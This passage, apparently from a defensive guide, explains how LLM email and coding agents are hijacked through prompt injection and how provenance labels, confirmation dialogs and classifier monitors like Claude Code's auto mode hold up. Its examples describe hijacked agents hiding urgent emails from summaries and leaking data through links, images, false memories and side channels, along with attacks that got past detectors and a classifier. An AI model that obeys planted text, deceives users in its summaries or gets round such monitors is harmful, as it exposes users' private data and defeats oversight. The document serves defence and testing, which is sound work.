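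An attacker can still decide whether an event appears and what it says, but he can't turn the event into a payment. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so ten such answers would let him choose among 1,024 combinations. A team should therefore limit how many of these answers can influence one task.

Costa and colleagues tested several planners on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the forced yes-or-no answers. The second column counts successful attacks, excluding cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns give the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

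| Planner | Successful attacks | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Planner that can never open hidden text, with checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

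Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84 percent of tasks, while FIDES with checks completed only 50 percent. FIDES still did 8 percentage points better than the simple agent with the same checks. That lead grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, which handled the hidden names better.

AgentDojo doesn't label untrusted fields, so the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks uses. The zeros therefore show only that the checks work when the labels cover every place the attacker can write, and a real team won't have a list of those places.

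Narisetty and colleagues add that nobody has yet put together independent adaptive testing of these systems like the testing that broke the filters and trained models. Rewording an email should help an attacker less against these systems, because the email keeps its untrusted label however persuasive it is. The attacker would have to look for a wrong label, a harmful action that the policy permits, or a leak that the labels don't cover.

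### When the content has to decide

When an employee tells the assistant to do whatever Priya asks in her last email, the right action depends on the email's contents. CaMeL's planner can't write a program for this request because it can't read the email. FIDES can read it, but then blocks most actions Priya might have requested unless the user endorses them.

Researchers disagree about how often an agent's actions need to depend on untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant should very rarely let outside text determine its actions, so a sufficiently flexible plan would cover most uses. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions or answer depend on the content in about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including 5 percent of office tasks, 10 percent of travel tasks, 44 percent of banking tasks and 43 percent of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks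 tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks as needing a new plan along the way. The two counts probably differ because a plan written in advance can contain a condition, such as paying a bill only if it is overdue. Li and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo makes defences that stick to their first plan look better than they are, and they built a harder benchmark.

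AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, with 560 attack cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the buyer to log in first, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The table gives results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

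| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score is uninformative here. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its fixed program. That explanation fits, since they chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. Because of that choice, the result doesn't show how many everyday requests CaMeL could complete.

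The policies may also have contributed to CaMeL's failures. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark study, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. It also classes 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, and CaMeL failed on those too. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, but CaMeL is designed to ask the user when a policy blocks a call.

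Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table between security and usefulness, and Li and colleagues consider it much more suitable for real use. But they tested with a fixed attack, and they describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. Nasr and colleagues broke the same model in 96 percent of cases when they could adapt their attacks. AgentDyn therefore provides strong evidence about how much defenses reduce usefulness, but much weaker evidence about security.

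A fixed plan can fail even when nothing is attacking the agent. Xiang and colleagues give the examples of a web service that has changed and a missing software package. When an agent is debugging a program, nobody can predict which files it will need to read or run. The researchers conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their permissions.

But each revision gives outside text another chance to influence the agent. DRIFT starts with a plan based only on the user's request, then uses one model to judge proposed changes and another to delete hostile text. It completed 30 to 37 percent of the AgentDyn tasks with the three commercial models, and at most 3.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. Xiang and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker might still mislead the models that make those judgements.

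Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual way of counting what labels cost. Published comparisons set an agent that must finish a task without help against an undefended one that may do anything. In practice, they argue, a company wouldn't let the undefended agent act without supervision, so a person would have to approve its consequential actions. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish with no approval at all, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

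| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Simple agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Simple agent that asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES. It shows the planner which labels and policies apply, and requires the planner to give a reason before opening hidden text. Many of FIDES's failures occurred because the planner opened text that the task didn't require, and the checks then blocked the next step. Labels can let an agent do more on its own when the team would otherwise have required approval for its actions.

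The researchers also tried Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse imitations of GitLab and Reddit. They marked users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and menus as trusted. Attacks diverted a simple agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the simple agent. But the user's task was always to upvote or comment on a post, so the agent never had to decide anything based on what a post said.

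### False facts and misleading summaries

Labels can stop some false facts that an input filter would miss. In the refund case by Zhang and colleagues, a buyer's evidence made a higher amount look correct, although the user had told the agent to take the amount from the order record. A policy can require the amount to come only from that record, so a payment based on the buyer's text fails the check, however plausible the text is. But the team has to know in advance which source each value must come from.

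A stricter rule of this kind also prevents useful work. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. If it barred untrusted text from the body too, the assistant could not send a colleague anything it had found on the web.

Labels are no better than rules about tool calls at stopping a misleading summary. Even when the planner is untouched and every label is correct, the reader may have left out a complaint or given a false account number. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only changed text as successes, so their result of zero successful attacks doesn't cover misleading summaries either.

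The answer can also trick the user into leaking private data. In his 2023 post, Willison imagined a reader model that encodes the text it has received and tells the user to paste the result into a form on a website. This can leak the data even if the product blocks every link and image. He generally distrusts AI filters against injection, but thought a model that warns users about such requests might be worthwhile, because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

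The product can also use the labels in its display, to show which email a summary came from and mark it as an outsider's claim. If the summary contains an account number, code can compare it with the supplier's record and show a warning when they differ. A complaint missing from a summary is harder to catch, because ordinary code has no second version of the summary to check against. For messages where an omission would do harm, the product should show the original beside the summary.

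### Wrong labels

All these checks depend on the data being labelled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted by default is safer, because a forgotten label then makes a task fail visibly and a developer can fix it. The user's own request can also be mislabelled as trusted if she has pasted a stranger's text into it.

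One of the FIDES tests shows how easily data that an outsider can control gets labeled as trusted. The user asked a banking agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and hidden, but the dates and amounts were trusted because none of AgentDojo's attacks used them. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading any description, which the policy allowed. But a stranger who sends the user money chooses the amount, so in a real bank he could use it to influence that decision.

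Labelling everything from outside as untrusted avoids this mistake but makes the assistant less useful. A team can sometimes do better by labelling the parts of a message separately. Mail servers can verify a sender's address, and the receiving system writes some timestamps itself, so the team can trust both even when it can't trust the body of the email. But a verified address shows only which account sent the message, and an attacker may have taken over that account.

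Labels also have to stay attached when text is stored or summarized. Otherwise, the system can later treat an outsider's text as the user's own words, as could happen in Claude Code and Codex. The system's code should give each summary the combined label of everything that went into it.

### Leaks through the agent's behaviour

A label travels with data, but an attacker can also learn private information by observing what the agent does. Security researchers call this a side channel. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two against its own system, as Narisetty and colleagues describe. One arises when a visible action depends indirectly on private data, and the other when the attacker triggers an error. The paper also discusses a leak through timing, which CaMeL's software reduces.

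For example, suppose the assistant opens a supplier's web page only if a confidential contract contains a penalty clause. The request includes nothing from the contract, but the supplier can see it in the server log and infer that the clause exists. Errors can leak information in the same way. If hostile text makes the program stop only when a private value meets some condition, the attacker can tell whether it does by seeing whether the next request arrives.

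FIDES has this gap as well. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, private data can't change what an outsider sees. Private data may still affect which steps the agent takes. They consider closing the gap too restrictive, because it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential.

Such a leak is slow because each observation typically reveals only one yes-or-no answer. As with the prepared web addresses, short secrets such as login codes are more at risk than long documents.

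### What products do, and where a team can start

Several products ask the user to make these decisions. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat, used in the programming tool Visual Studio Code, runs read-only tools without asking and requires approval for others. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Computer Use also ask before consequential actions. The researchers say the products' rules for when to ask lack the information that labels would provide, so the products sometimes ask needlessly and sometimes fail to ask when they should.

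A widely used product now includes a simple provenance check. Anthropic's web_fetch tool, the target of the attack with the made-up coffee shop, lets Claude open an address or blocks it depending on where the address came from. Teams can also try the full approach, using the code and tutorial Microsoft has published for FIDES.

The email assistant can use different designs for different requests. For summaries, a reader without tools is enough, as long as the product displays the reader's answer without links or remote images. When the employee names both the action and the recipient, as in sending the floor plan to the supplier, the planner can write a fixed program and take the address from the company directory. These two kinds of request need little or no replanning.

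For requests like the one about Priya's email, the assistant can open the email, but code should then withhold every tool that sends, pays or deletes, and let the assistant prepare a draft. These tools must stay unavailable until the email's text and anything derived from it have left the context. If the employee wants to move on to something else, the product should start a fresh conversation and carry over only her own words.

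## Asking the user before acting

When an employee tells the email assistant to do whatever Priya asks in her last email, no rule written in advance can determine whether to send the resulting draft, but the employee can, because she knows what she wanted. A product can use that knowledge by asking for confirmation, which means pausing before an action until the user approves it. If she asked for a summary and the assistant tried to open the payroll file, she would know that her request gave it no reason to.

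Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that asks the user before every consequential action. They count messages to the user's coworkers as consequential, because an injection could make the assistant ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. They expect a vigilant user to stop many attacks, such as mail to the wrong recipient, but she might still miss data hidden in invisible characters. Reviewing a message is also much harder by voice than on a desktop screen.

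### When the user's click completes the theft

In the Slack AI and Copilot attacks, the user sent out private data by clicking a plausible link with the data hidden in its address. In the Copilot attack, the planted email also contained instructions for Copilot to remind the user to click for details, as Embrace The Red shows. Neither product presented the click as approval to send the data, but it had the same effect.

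A real confirmation can fail in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking the user lets the attacker target the user's judgement. An attacker who controls the model also controls any explanation it writes for the user.

People rarely notice when an assistant misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with hijacked assistants on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate when one résumé contained a hidden note. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack and 2.7 percent identified it correctly, although 75.3 percent had felt confident they could perceive AI risks. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the assistant by making it seem transparent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were quick to check. The detection figures cover deception in general, so they don't show how often people would catch a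 bad request in a confirmation dialog.

### What the dialog has to show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how the content of a dialog affects the decision. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so a dialog that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

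The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the dialog. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
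| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor's case, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to him. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the statement itself is uncertain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps.

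Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The volunteers saw far more of them than an employee would, which probably kept them alert.

For an informed decision, a confirmation should meet four conditions:

- The product's code fills in the dialog from the tool call and its own records, never from the model's description. It then carries out exactly what the user approved, and asks again if any detail changes.
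- The dialog shows the exact recipient, data and effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. These showed a command, such as one that runs a setup script, but not what it would do to the user's files.
- The dialog names the untrusted source that prompted the action. Provenance labels supply this information. If the code can't tell which of several sources was responsible, it should list them all.
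- Such dialogs appear seldom enough that the user still reads them.

Most current products do not meet this standard. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line, and some products ask only whether to allow "this action".

### A bad and a good dialog for the email assistant

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the flooring supplier the floor plan, but a hidden instruction in the supplier's last email makes the assistant attach the renovation budget. The assistant's permissions cover both files, so the confirmation is the last chance to stop the budget from being sent.

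| | Bad dialog | Good dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Not shown | You asked: "Send the flooring supplier our floor plan" |
| Action | "I've prepared the documents the supplier needs. Shall I send them?" | Send one email with one attachment |
| Recipient | "The supplier" | The supplier's full address, marked as outside the company |
| Data | Not shown | "Renovation budget.xlsx", with a preview; the full text of the email |
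| Effect | Not shown | The supplier will be able to read the whole file. You cannot recall it |
| Source | Not shown | Before choosing this file, the assistant read the supplier's email of 9:14 (open) |
| Buttons | Yes / Always allow | Send / Choose another file / Cancel |

The model wrote the bad dialog, so the supplier could influence its wording. Everything in it is plausible, and clicking "Always allow" would also stop the system from asking about future requests. The good dialog shows the employee "floor plan" and "Renovation budget" a few lines apart, so she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about prompt injection.

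The good dialog still works only if she notices the difference. It would help less if she had asked for "the documents he needs", because the budget might then be a reasonable choice. The message must also go out exactly as previewed, without invisible characters.

### How quickly people stop reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands. To test whether users were careless, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

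About 17 percent of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent refused it after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this drop approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why about 83 percent approved the command early on, so asking less often would solve only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users.

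Users also turn the questions off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files involved automatic approval. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

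*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that asking users fewer questions did not lead to better answers. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for.

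People who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions overall.

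The study had no outside attacker, and some participants may have welcomed the extras. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result is a reason not to let users decide which actions the assistant should ask about, because most will postpone the decision and many will then approve.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

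A product can instead ask the user to approve a plan before work begins. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single requests. In the study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could also add, delete, split and reword steps before the agent started.

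Plan approval has a security advantage if the product writes the plan from the user's request alone, because no attacker has had a chance to influence the plan when the user decides. A question about a single step usually comes after the agent has read untrusted content, and it may leave out the earlier steps that make the action harmful, as in the auditor's case.

A user who approves an assistant's plan can't check details that don't exist yet. An employee who approves "reply to the supplier" hasn't seen the reply, and hidden text in the supplier's email can still change it.

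The email assistant can ask the employee to approve a plan at the start and to confirm the finished message before it is sent. Code enforces the approved plan. If the assistant proposes another step, the product shows the employee that change and the source the assistant had just read. The assistant can read mail and search the approved folder without asking again. For a request with only one consequential step, the final confirmation is enough.

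### What the Auto Mode figures show

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most questions to the user with a classifier, a model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Anthropic made it the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits within the project skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to influence its decision.

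The classifier's fast first check stops anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews what the first stopped. Together they blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary use at Anthropic. They missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

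In the experiment with the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. This is good evidence that the classifier is better than an inattentive person at stopping openly dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least 7 on a scale of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database.

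We therefore can't infer from the comparison how often either mode causes harm. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm (6.3 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.6). Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode at random, so people may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The figures are even less informative about deliberate attacks. They cover harm from any cause, and Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes. Unlike an agent that deletes the wrong database, an attacker is trying to get past the classifier, and can study which actions it permits to find one that serves his purpose.

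Anthropic's separate tests with attacks are more relevant. The security firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer in Codex, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer.

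Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode itself. The classifier missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A researcher later bypassed the classifier in a small test.

A team can reasonably use such a classifier for routine actions that users would otherwise approve without reading. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, also found that commercial agents often offer only two choices: frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

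### Which actions deserve a question

The email assistant should ask when an action is hard to undo, often legitimate, and simple enough for the employee to judge from the dialog. Sending a file outside the company, giving someone access to a shared folder, paying a new supplier and carrying out a request from Priya's email all meet these conditions. Running a script does not, because most employees can't tell whether it is safe, so a sandbox is the better protection.

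Hossain and colleagues suggest letting code handle clear cases and asking people about uncertain ones. They tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions or that it can't assess. With no human involved, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs with the monitor, compared with 52 without it. The agent finished 100 of 120 harmless runs with the monitor, compared with 104 without it. When the researchers withheld part of the activity record, the monitor blocked far more legitimate work. They would send these cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

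A product doesn't need to interrupt the user before an action if it can make that action reversible. Deleted mail can go to a folder the assistant can't empty, and calendar changes can have an undo button. For a similar reason, Anthropic lets Claude edit project files without asking, because programmers can review the edits in their version history. An undo button can't retrieve data that has already been sent, but delaying outgoing mail by a few minutes gives the user time to cancel. When the product must still ask, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the action can be undone and requiring stronger confirmation if it can't.

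Even with the employee's approval, the assistant should be unable to send out passwords or login codes, forward a whole mailbox, change its own permissions, or pay into an account whose number appears only in an email. Auto mode's classifier is similarly designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. An employee who needs to forward her whole mailbox can do it herself in the mail program.

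## Handling reports and testing the product

Even a careful team will leave gaps in some of its limits, and outside researchers often find them first. In 2024, Slack, Microsoft and OpenAI each dismissed a report that described part or all of a working attack, and later fixed the problem.

### Three reports and three first answers

| | Slack AI | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT app for macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
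| First report | 14 August: the whole attack | 17 January: invisible characters only | May: false memories only |
| Vendor's first decision | 19 August: insufficient evidence, intended behaviour | 18 January: low severity | Closed as a model safety issue |
| Researcher showed the whole attack | 14–15 August | 10 February | June |
| Attack stopped | 20 August | By 2 July | September |
| Researcher published | 20 August | 24 August | 20 September |

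PromptArmor sent Slack extra videos and screenshots on 15 August and said it intended to publish. In a reply that PromptArmor quotes, Slack said on 19 August that the message in the first video was in a public channel, where any member of the workspace could read it. PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack announced the patch on 21 August without describing it, and wrote that it had "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about attacks through uploaded files and got no answer.

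Microsoft closed Johann Rehberger's first report after a day. He replied that the invisible characters would be more than a minor problem as part of a longer attack, but got no answer. After he used them to steal sales figures, Microsoft opened a case on 13 February. In April it asked him to wait until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on a "comprehensive fix". On 2 July he noticed that his attack no longer worked. These dates come from Rehberger's own account on Embrace The Red, but Microsoft read a draft before he published it and raised no concerns.

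Rehberger's first report to OpenAI about memory described how he had used a document to convince ChatGPT that he was over 100 years old and lived in the Matrix, according to Futurism. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration in which a false memory leaked every later conversation. OpenAI blocked the leak in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, but web pages could still write memories. Tenable's later advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, describes planting such memories through the comment sections of news sites and blogs, and lists the problem as unpatched.

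### Each link judged alone

Each of the three companies assessed one step of the attack and found it harmless or intended. An employee is allowed to search public channels, an invisible character does nothing by itself, and a false memory about someone's age does no harm. The harm came from combining such a step with a way to reach private data and a way to send it out.

Microsoft and OpenAI had some excuse, because their first reports showed only one step of an attack, and a security team can't build a full attack from every oddity it receives. Slack was shown the whole attack but checked only one step against its permissions. OpenAI, however, also knew about both parts of the attack on its product, because Rehberger had reported in April 2023 that images could be used to leak data and had warned in December that the phone app still lacked the check against this.

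Most of the delay came after the first decision. Microsoft's first decision added 23 days, from 18 January until Rehberger sent the full attack, and the fix then took up to 143 days. A quicker and more accurate first judgement would have helped, but users also needed some protection while the engineers worked. A vendor can protect them by switching off a risky feature or not displaying outside links. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (August 2026) reported that xAI's assistant Grok was still leaking user data through an attack xAI had known about since June.

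### Rules for a team that receives reports

Severity should depend on the worst attack that a weakness makes possible. The assessor can go through the four steps from planted text to loss, assume that the model will obey, and check which steps the product already allows. If someone reports that the office email assistant displays images from outside servers, the team should rate the report as theft of the payroll file, because the assistant can already read an outsider's invoice and search shared files. That rating should stand even if the researcher showed only a harmless image. The team should also keep its list of unfixed minor weaknesses, because a new feature may add the step that an attack lacked.

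Microsoft handled the three weaknesses behind SearchLeak, a later attack on Copilot, as one chain with a single public identifier, CVE-2026-42824. A link supplied the user's request, an image loaded before the filter could remove it, and the attack used a Bing server to get around the browser's list of permitted sites.

The severity was still disputed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a maximum severity of critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) says that it was Varonis, which found the flaw, that called it critical, and that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, partly because the victim had to click a link. But The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the link was on microsoft.com. A required click shouldn't lower a rating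 much when a careful user would have no reason to avoid it.

One person or group should be responsible for both model behaviour and product security. OpenAI's label of "model safety issue" was accurate only in the narrow sense that the model had relied on a document it shouldn't have. The fix for the leak was in the app's code, and a team that only trains models couldn't have made it. Whoever is responsible needs authority over the model's instructions, the tools, the memory and every app that displays an answer.

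The team should turn every attack it blocks into a test and run that test on each new app and feature. ChatGPT's Mac and Android apps shipped with a vulnerability that OpenAI had fixed on its website months earlier. In 2023, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Bing Chat that let attackers leak data through images. In May 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described images leaking data again, through emails written by a new agent.

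Tests also have to cover every place where text can enter. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that, according to the security firm Rein Security, a retailer filtered its assistant's chat box more strictly than its search box, so the researchers used the search box. Rein doesn't name the retailer, and it argues against relying on products that inspect only prompts and answers.

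When a team adds a data source or tool, it should review its threat model, the written account of who might attack the product, where their text can enter and what they could gain. Slack AI began reading files on the day PromptArmor reported the attack that used messages. After OpenAI connected ChatGPT to email and cloud storage, Radware found four ways to abuse the connections, including hidden text in a file the user uploads (TechRadar, *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*).

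A tool can also leak data in a way nobody intended. ChatGPT can run Python code in an environment that is supposed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research found a hidden channel out of that environment and used it to send a summary of a user's content to an outside server, with no warning or request for approval.

### Building a test that counts actions

A team can test a copy of the email assistant on an invented mailbox. The team plants secrets that exist nowhere else, such as a made-up salary in the payroll file and a fake login code, and sets up email addresses and a web server to stand in for the attacker's. The network blocks all other destinations, so a successful attack can't hurt anyone.

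As in AgentDojo, code then checks the outcome. It inspects the sent mail, calendar, memory, shared files and the test server's log. Any unexpected request to that server should count as a failure, even if the secret doesn't appear in it, because an attacker can disguise the secret or convey it through the order of requests.

The assistant's answer is poor evidence of whether an attack worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which most attacks had to do harm and leave no trace in the answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out and gives an otherwise normal summary. Code can detect this attack from the tool call. When the only harm is a misleading answer, the tester needs known facts to compare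 it with, such as a planted complaint that the summary should mention.

The same run should measure whether the assistant finds the right invoice and writes the requested reply, both with and without an attack present.

### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft researchers organised a contest that followed much of this design, using an assistant very like the one in the office. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 attempts over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

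Each participant wrote one email to a simulated user whose assistant could send mail. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specific message to a specific address. In two of the four scenarios, the assistant's context always included the attacker's email, among either two or ten messages. In the other two, a search had to find the email first. In the hardest scenario, the outgoing message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

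The main phase combined these scenarios with two models and five defences to make 40 versions. The defences were spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a detector called TaskTracker that looks for changes in a model's internal calculations after it reads outside text, a language model asked to judge each email, and all four together. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which stages they had passed. They couldn't see the assistant's answers or the exact name of its mail tool.

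Of about 371,000 emails in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model's context, and the detectors did not flag 180,000 of those. The assistant called the mail tool in response to 7,200 of the unflagged emails. In about 3,000 of these cases, less than 1 percent of all attempts, it used both the right address and the right contents. The detectors flagged another 21,400 emails that would otherwise have succeeded. The assistant called the tool for 19 percent of the flagged emails but 4 percent of the unflagged ones, so emails worded mildly enough to pass the detectors often failed to make it act.

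The result looks quite different when counted by team. The middle column below gives the share of teams that beat GPT-4o mini in the hardest scenario, out of those that tried. The last column averages all four scenarios and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
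| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported |

A company could truthfully report that under 1 percent of attempts succeeded, even though most teams that attacked its detector got past it. The number of attempts varied enormously between teams, but a tester who stopped after ten could easily have found no successful attack.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody in that phase beat GPT-4o mini when all the defences were in place. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed so much at once that they can't say which change helped most. The phase also used only the two scenarios without a search.

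The contest also shows why tests of a defense should measure whether the model can still do useful work. With spotlighting and a long context, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3, the other model in the contest. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't process the altered text properly, in which case it would also have been of little use to honest users.

Old attacks from the contest still worked some of the time on models that weren't part of it. Without any refinement, they succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini, 32 percent against Meta SecAlign and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks against GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time. The contest attacks are public, so a team can use them as a starting set. They all try to make the model send an email, so a team has to adapt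 them to test deletions or payments.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a single model more closely. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI ran AgentDojo on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI fixed faults in the benchmark and added three kinds of attack: running a program from an unknown address, stealing data in bulk, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

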